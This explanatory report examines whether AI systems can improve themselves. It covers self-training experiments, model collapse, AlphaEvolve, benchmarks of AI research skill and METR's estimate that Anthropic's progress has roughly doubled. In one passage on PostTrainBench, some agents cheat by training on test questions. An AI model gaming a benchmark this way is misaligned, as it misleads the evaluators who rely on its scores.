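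For one run based on R-Zero, they gave the model eight attempts at each of 500 problems that it had not trained on:

| Round | Correct at first attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

After the peak, the model kept training on a shrinking set of its own solutions. By round 15, even with eight attempts, it failed many problems it could solve earlier. The variety of its solutions had already shrunk slightly between rounds 2 and 4, while its first-attempt score was still rising. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* cites earlier work with the same pattern, in which models also got worse at unfamiliar tasks.

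Wang and colleagues explain the decline by a lack of new information. To measure this, they train a very small language model on the text from one round and test how well it predicts the text from the next. Their score for round t is

C_t = (average surprise at the new text) − (average surprise at the old text).

If the small model matches the old text perfectly, the score equals D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old), where D measures how far the new text departs from the old and H measures how varied each text is. For example, if the average surprise in the first round is 2.0 for the old text and 2.3 for the new, the score is the difference, 0.3. A later round with averages of 2.00 and 2.02 would score 0.02. The system, ATRI, stops when the score stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. It also gives more weight to unusual questions and answers during training.

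ATRI had the highest average scores in the researchers' comparison, raising the 4B model from 42.6 to 53.6 in mathematics and the 8B model from 49.3 to 58.9. R-Diverse reached 52.6 and 56.5. About two-thirds of the gain from ATRI's two additions on the 4B model came from the stopping rule. To improve the model further, the researchers had to bring in outside problems. Training the round-five model on these raised the score to 55.7.

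The information score is flawed as a general measure, since a page of random letters would score highest because the small model would find it hardest to predict. The score works here because the other checks remove most nonsense. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) makes the related argument that self-play can continue only if each round's data contain more that the model can learn, and that a good reward is necessary for this but not sufficient.

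### Model collapse and forgetting

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one text out of 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. Later models then cannot recover it from such texts alone. The risk is greatest when a model's own text replaces the original data and is not filtered for quality.

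Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this condition on the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens (short pieces of text) and then trained on them. No setting improved the average score on six standard tests, and after three rounds the scores had fallen by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Keeping only the text that was most or least predictable to the model did not help either.

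The training procedure did not cause the decline. When the 7B model trained on the same amount of text from a collection made for its later training, its average rose from 59.9 to 60.6, whereas training on its own text lowered it to 59.7. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 with the collection and fell to 64.5 with its own text. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains come from outside intelligence that people have built into the procedure. That fits the other experiments, but some of this help needs no further human work. Once someone has written a program that runs code, for example, it can check millions of answers a day. The decline that Nakamura and colleagues found was also slow, and they could not test models as large as the leading commercial ones.

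Forgetting has a different cause. When a network trains on new material without also training on the old, the changes can overwrite what it learned before, even if every example is correct. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on them declined gradually but did not collapse. They had not tried to prevent this, and they suggest penalising updates that make earlier answers worse. A system that needs to improve through hundreds of small updates would have to prevent this forgetting or regularly retrain on old material, which would add computation to each round.

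### Whether the rate of improvement rises

A learning system with a fixed structure can improve sharply when it can generate unlimited practice and check the results exactly. Board games meet both conditions, and so do many programming tasks and formal mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system produced in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. These domains matter for AI research because so much of it is programming, but there is no such check for whether a research idea is worth a month of work.

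None of these experiments shows a rate of improvement that keeps rising. R-Zero gained about five points in its first round and less than one in each of the next two, and SEAL's gains slowed after two rounds. Time was not the main obstacle, because the gains ran out long before a year's worth of rounds. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, a full round took less than two days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so more than 180 rounds would fit in a year.

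Zhang and colleagues write that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. SEAL comes closer to this than the others, because practice made the model a better learner. Before practice, training on statements it wrote about one passage raised its score by 7.0 points over the untrained model. After practice, the gain was 14.3 points. But Zweiger and colleagues did not test whether being a better learner also helped the model improve its self-edits faster, and the slowdown after two rounds does not suggest that it did.

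One result hints that gains from self-training could instead grow with each round. Absolute Zero raised the combined average by 5.7 points for a 3B model, 10.2 for a 7B model and 13.2 for a 14B model, and on tests similar to its practice tasks, only the 3B model appeared to level off. If stronger models gain more from self-training, a model that has made itself stronger should gain more from the next round. However, these models differed in size, which self-training cannot change, and in R-Zero, later rounds added less to a model that had already improved. Huang and colleagues also report that a model does better after ordinary training on labelled problems if it has gone through R-Zero first. That could mean that it learns faster, or only that it starts from a higher level.

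All of these language models were small by current standards, and percentage scores become harder to raise as they approach 100. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what stops a self-improvement loop than about how far a leading model could go. In the self-play runs, the loop stopped when the model's own output no longer contained anything new and correct to learn. The R-Zero results suggest that a larger model may take longer to reach that point. A model that keeps receiving results from outside may also take longer. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems could get past a shortage of human text by training on their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

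## Experiments in which AI systems design and train other AI systems

The experiments so far all kept either the weights or the architecture and learning rule fixed. An AI that trains a successor can change all three without editing itself, and the limits of its own weights don't apply to the new model. If the successor turns out worse, its developers can discard it.

The drawback is that every full round needs a training run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, with cheaper computing contributing a factor of about 1.5 and higher spending about 2.5. If spending kept growing at that rate, a round that costs $1 billion this year would be followed by one that costs $2.5 billion next year. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about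 a third each year. This makes it cheaper to match last year's best model, but the cost of building a better model than today's still rises. Most experiments therefore use small models or try to improve one component of a large one.

### Automated architecture search

Neural architecture search was an early attempt to automate the design of networks. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose layouts for others. It tried 12,800 small image-recognition networks and was rewarded according to each one's accuracy. The best was about as good as the leading human designs. But people had decided what the search could vary, such as the size of the filters in each layer and the connections between layers. They had to limit these options because testing a layout meant training it, and ten options for each of 20 layers already give 10²⁰ layouts. The search could therefore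 only arrange known parts, not invent a new kind of layer or change the learning rule. Evolutionary programs, which make new candidates by altering earlier ones, had a similar limit because people wrote the permitted alterations by hand, whereas a language model can propose any change that it can express as code.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that uses language models in this way. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

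1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to particular passages of the parent.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, then runs and scores the new program.
5. It adds promising programs to the database, where they can become parents themselves.

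The original version of AlphaEvolve used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ideas. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first, so it rejects most bad ones with little computing. It needs only thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single program.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. It did worse when it always started from the original program, so building on earlier improvements helped. It also did worse with only a small language model. The second result matters for self-improvement because it suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better.

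Some of the programs AlphaEvolve improves help to train Gemini, although AlphaEvolve does not normally edit itself. Training involves multiplying huge tables of numbers, which the computer splits into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables and on the chip. Novikov and colleagues collected table shapes from real use, let AlphaEvolve search for a better rule for choosing tile sizes on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

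This is the clearest example of a small closed loop, because Gemini models found a change that speeds up the training of later Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues report that the engineering work took days instead of several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the previous time at weeks.

A 1% reduction would shorten a 90-day training run by about 22 hours. The two percentages imply that the operation took up roughly 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Further gains have to come mostly from other parts of training.

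Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback loops take "on the order of months". If the loop ran four times a year and saved 1% each time, training would take about 4% less time after a year. By comparison, algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. Matching that would take about 110 separate 1% savings a year. This isn't impossible, because AlphaEvolve can work on many components at once, but each component needs its own evaluator, and improving it can save only a limited amount of time.

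Some of AlphaEvolve's other results also help AI development. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it made an important part of a model already in use 32% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, although other design software later found the same saving independently. These gains add up, but the loop would accelerate only if each improved Gemini found larger or more frequent savings than the last, which Novikov and colleagues did not measure.

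A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. The update lists no further reduction in Gemini's training time. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's. Both announcements report only successes chosen by the developer, so they cannot show how often the system fails.

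People still do an important part of the work. AlphaEvolve can search for days without help, but someone must first work out what it should search for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### Tests with an exact score

Some tests measure directly how well an AI can improve the training of another model. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. *The Research Loop*, a commentary on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), gives these average results:

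| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 3× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 52× |

Anthropic has estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up, so the later model's speed-up is far larger than a person could achieve in a working day. The speed-up achieved by the models rose about 17-fold in 11 months.

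The rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of programming, but weak evidence about how much faster AI progress will be. Code that can run 52 times as fast on the same task must have been very inefficient to begin with, whereas engineers have spent years optimising the code that trains leading models, so the result does not mean that Claude could make that training 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini is a better guide to what one change can achieve there, though it comes from an older system that worked on a single operation.

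PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, tests whether an agent can train a better model, which is a different ability from making code run faster. The agent receives a small language model that has learned only to predict text, and has ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a particular test. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method and run the training. In the first published results, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions.

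The developers had far more time and computation, but the agents needed to do well on only one test at a time, while the official versions have to be useful for many purposes. On a test of using software tools, one agent's model scored 89% and the official version 67%. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions. These results are from early 2026, and newer agents may well do better.

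RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from the evaluation organisation METR, compares AI agents with human experts under different time limits. In late 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. The agents quickly found obvious improvements, but the experts made better use of additional time. Current models are much stronger, so these results no longer show how long experts need to overtake agents. Still, the comparison shows why a test of a few hours can exaggerate how well an agent would do on a project lasting months.

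Agents have since beaten strong human results in longer searches. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents did better than human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. It also mentions OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. This is successor training in a real company, but the new model was smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's technical report on the models does not mention the contribution.

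All of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate, so an agent can make a change, see whether the score rises, and try again hundreds of times. Much AI research has no such score. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, what evidence would answer them, and when to abandon an idea.

### Research without an exact score

Some developers have tested whether AI systems can do open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to scientific conferences. In 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, the AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop for review. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

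Acceptance is hard to interpret, though, because reviewers often disagree. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success.

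Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up their findings. The original authors then graded the agent's papers, acting as conference reviewers.

One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tabular data has become less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPUs and internet access.

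The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Detecting lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did not.

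The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the reviewers noted that these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents chose poorly what to do next. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no approach of this kind could work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

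While the agents worked, another copy of the model reviewed their drafts as a conference referee would. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims, but they never started again with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

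Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether their first setup had caused the poor results. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It used up its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The researchers also tried to improve the results by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier trial runs and asking it to improve the agent's scaffold, a small test of one AI improving another AI researcher. Claude had little success, making sweeping changes based on single examples and leaving the main problems unfixed.

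The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. NeurIPS is a demanding standard that most human submissions fail to meet, although scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had restricted. The results are good evidence that AI systems can have strong engineering skill without equally good research judgement, but much weaker evidence about how long that gap will last.

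### From scored tasks to research progress

Success on scored tasks shows that an agent can do much of the practical work of AI research, but not that it can choose the right work, as the two rejected papers demonstrate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI systems could improve quickly at optimising benchmarks for AI research without improving as much at other valuable tasks. Some kinds of algorithmic improvement could also be slower than others and hold back the whole loop.

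How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress comes from open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the Transformer. If a computer can score most of these improvements, agents could make rapid progress without much research judgement. But scoring them can be hard, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

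Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 50 for engineering, 30 waiting for experiments, and 20 deciding what to try. If AI makes the engineering 50 times as fast, the project still takes 51 days, so research goes only about twice as fast. If AI also makes the decisions instantly, the project takes 31 days, a little over three times as fast. Running several projects at once would increase total output, but they would compete for the same computers. On these numbers, even a huge speed-up in engineering would not produce several years of progress in one year unless AI also took over the decisions or needed fewer experiments.

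Better judgement about which experiments to run could do both. One way to develop it would be to have an AI reviewer score agents' open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could drive quick progress, because developers could train agents to write papers that it rates highly. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Testing whether the reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them strong papers as well as weak ones. Even a reviewer that passed this test might become less reliable once agents were trained to get high scores from it.

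## Measurements inside AI companies

The companies that train leading models can measure directly whether faster engineering speeds up their research as a whole, but outsiders rarely see the data. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, which also created RE-Bench, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for most of the increase.

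### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and studied test scores, training computation, headcount, code output and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

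The data included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Unreleased models matter because a company can use a new model in its own research long before the public gets it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

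METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, and puts them all on one scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

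METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. Training computation that grows at a steady rate produces steady progress, so computation could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. METR is confident that this is not the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

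The 80% refers to AI's share of the increase in speed, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7, and more than 60% of the current progress would have happened without AI.

Most of AI's contribution comes from helping Anthropic's researchers. Staff told METR that work done entirely by AI plays a smaller part, although METR saw signs that this will soon change. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

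METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data or computation would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Research tends to get harder as it advances, and much of AI progress depends on computation, so a large acceleration would probably require a large increase in something else. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result.

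### Reasons for doubt

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR, which also considered evidence other than the index, would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

The result depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. If the index underrated Anthropic's older models, and the true earlier rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, a recent rate of 19 points would be only about 1.5 times as fast. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models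 less to benchmarks than other companies do, to explain the difference.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a new training method can speed up progress for a while, whether people or AI systems invent it.

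Another doubt is whether the tasks in the index measure research judgement. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on "messy" tasks may not have accelerated as much. The agents whose two research papers were rejected by human reviewers showed a similar gap between engineering skill and research judgement. An index made mostly of checkable tasks could rise twice as fast as before while research judgement improved at the same rate.

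METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The hardest problem for readers is that they cannot see most of the evidence. Anthropic could remove anything not already public from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed the material to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk showing others how to reproduce it.

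METR writes that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The faster rise of the index is a measurement, and METR has published its size and uncertainty. The 80% figure and the absence of strong bottlenecks are closer to expert opinion, but they still deserve weight because METR's staff saw data that no other outsiders have described.

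### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had published more cautious estimates in the months before. Its August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

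| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2× |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2×, possibly more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Before METR's report | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7× |
| November | METR, using the capability index | 1.9× |

The figures differ partly because of the data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to having included newer models that were still unreleased. The September system card gave a lower limit, so it does not conflict with either figure.

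The estimates also measure different things. The August report was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's 1.9 includes speedups from any cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own effect is about 1.7. METR's central figures are therefore consistent with the claim that AI alone has not yet doubled the pace.

Anthropic's confidence in its August estimate was already falling. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer measured all of the models' improvement. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, a much better model can score about the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with publicly available models.

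It matters whether the true figure is slightly above or below 2, because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to faster research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands under this policy.

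### AI-written code

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if it includes scripts and experimental code. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

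Most of Claude's code seems to add to what engineers write rather than replace it. An engineer now merges eight lines for every one merged in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of them, people still write 1.6, which is more than before. Much of the other 6.4 is probably code that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand, and it is likely to be less valuable on average. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

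It may still imply a large gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code means that coding agents have more than doubled the output of each researcher. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple model:

output = code^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

Here s, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of code. If s is one-third and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of the new code is as useful as the old and the rest is worthless, useful code grows fourfold and output grows by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa's conclusion holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a model writes most of the lines. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

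### Surveys of staff

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by 4, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated an average factor of about 12, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

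A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubled pace for the company if the gain applies to only about 55% of the work. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them. In May it had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

METR's own experiments show how misleading such estimates can be. In early 2025 it had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the developers' own estimates of the effect were quite unreliable. By late 2025 the result had probably reversed. In METR's February 2026 update, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes the real gain may be much larger, because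 the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the experiment. These trials involved older models and a different kind of work, so they do not contradict the findings at Anthropic, but they are a good reason to trust measured progress more than people's impressions of their own speed.

### Automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

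The extrapolation covers a longer period than the data behind it, and the tasks easiest to hand over were probably handed over first. The 26% figure is also a poor measure of speed. Even if Claude did that share of the work instantly, that alone would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, which is well short of doubling the pace. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI still helps mainly as an assistant.

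In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. An agent that needs help can save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher has to remain available. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

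### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

These figures mainly concern successor training, the fourth class of system, with people directing the work. Other classes contribute to it, because better scaffolds make the agents more useful and models train on tasks that a computer can check. The figures are not evidence about programs that rewrite all of their own code.

Anthropic finished three models between July and October, which suggests that generation time may limit successor training less than a three-month training run would imply. Training runs can overlap, and Model 2 could have written code or produced training data for Model 4. But a new model cannot change the parts of a run that were finished before it existed, so three finished models do not amount to three full rounds of improvement.

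A doubled pace could come from a self-sustaining loop, in which each gain more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next, or from a tool that speeds up research once and then stops improving. A single growth rate for the past year cannot distinguish between the two. Progress worth 1.9 years could mean a steady pace, with 0.95 in each half of the year, or a rising one, with 0.7 in the first half and 1.2 in the second. The published estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not establish that the pace is rising, because they include different models and the first is only a lower limit. Better evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a series of models, each of which raised the measured pace of research by more than the one before. The gain reported in staff polls doubled within months, which may reflect such a pattern, but the polls are too unreliable to establish it.

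If rapid self-improvement means at least three years of progress in one year, METR's central estimate is also well short of it. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 2.8, is slightly below three. If the pace rose by another factor of 1.9 over the coming year, it would be about 3.6 times the old pace, which is above that threshold. METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration because it saw neither strong bottlenecks nor sharply diminishing returns.

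## Growth models: when repeated improvement speeds up and when it fades

The pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, and whether it keeps rising depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easiest improvements run out. Economists have modelled these effects for technology in general since the 1990s, and several authors have adapted their equations to AI. The equations are simple enough to solve by hand, but few of their inputs have reliable measurements.

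### The growth equation

Ord starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Its growth depends on the amount of research labour, L:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication of effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they repeat each other's work and need more coordination. With λ = 0.6, the increase is 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as A rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 29% unless research labour increases.

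With a constant number of human researchers, growth would therefore keep slowing down. AI labour is different because it increases with A. If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, H, then L = H × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β and k = δ × H^λ.

Ord writes r for this exponent. In the example, p is 1.1. Each doubling of A slows growth by 29% because ideas are harder to find and speeds it up by 52% because there is twice as much labour. Together, these effects make the growth rate about 7% higher than before.

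The returns to research, r, can be calculated from the same two exponents. Suppose research labour, L, grows by a fixed percentage every year. The growth rate of A then settles where the extra labour exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. At that point, λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. Cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as L, so each time it doubles, efficiency doubles λ/β times, which means r = λ/β.

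When β is positive, r and p both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so r is enough to tell whether growth accelerates. It is not enough to tell how quickly, because p also depends on β: p − 1 = β × (r − 1). For example, an r of 1.2 gives p = 1.1 if β is 0.5, but only p = 1.02 if β is 0.1.

The equation describes AI that becomes cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

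### Fading, steady and accelerating growth

To compare different values of p, let A start at 1 and set k to ln 2, about 0.693 per year, so that steady growth would double A every year. The solution is

A = (1 + (1 − p) × k × t)^(1/(1 − p)),

or simply 2^t if p is 1.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 32 | 70 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 135,000 |
| 14 | 34 | 16,384 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

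With p = 0.5, efficiency keeps growing, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 0.966 years and each later one takes about 6.7% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into about 14.4 years, when the curve reaches a vertical asymptote, or mathematical singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An asymptote is a sign that the equation must stop fitting before then.

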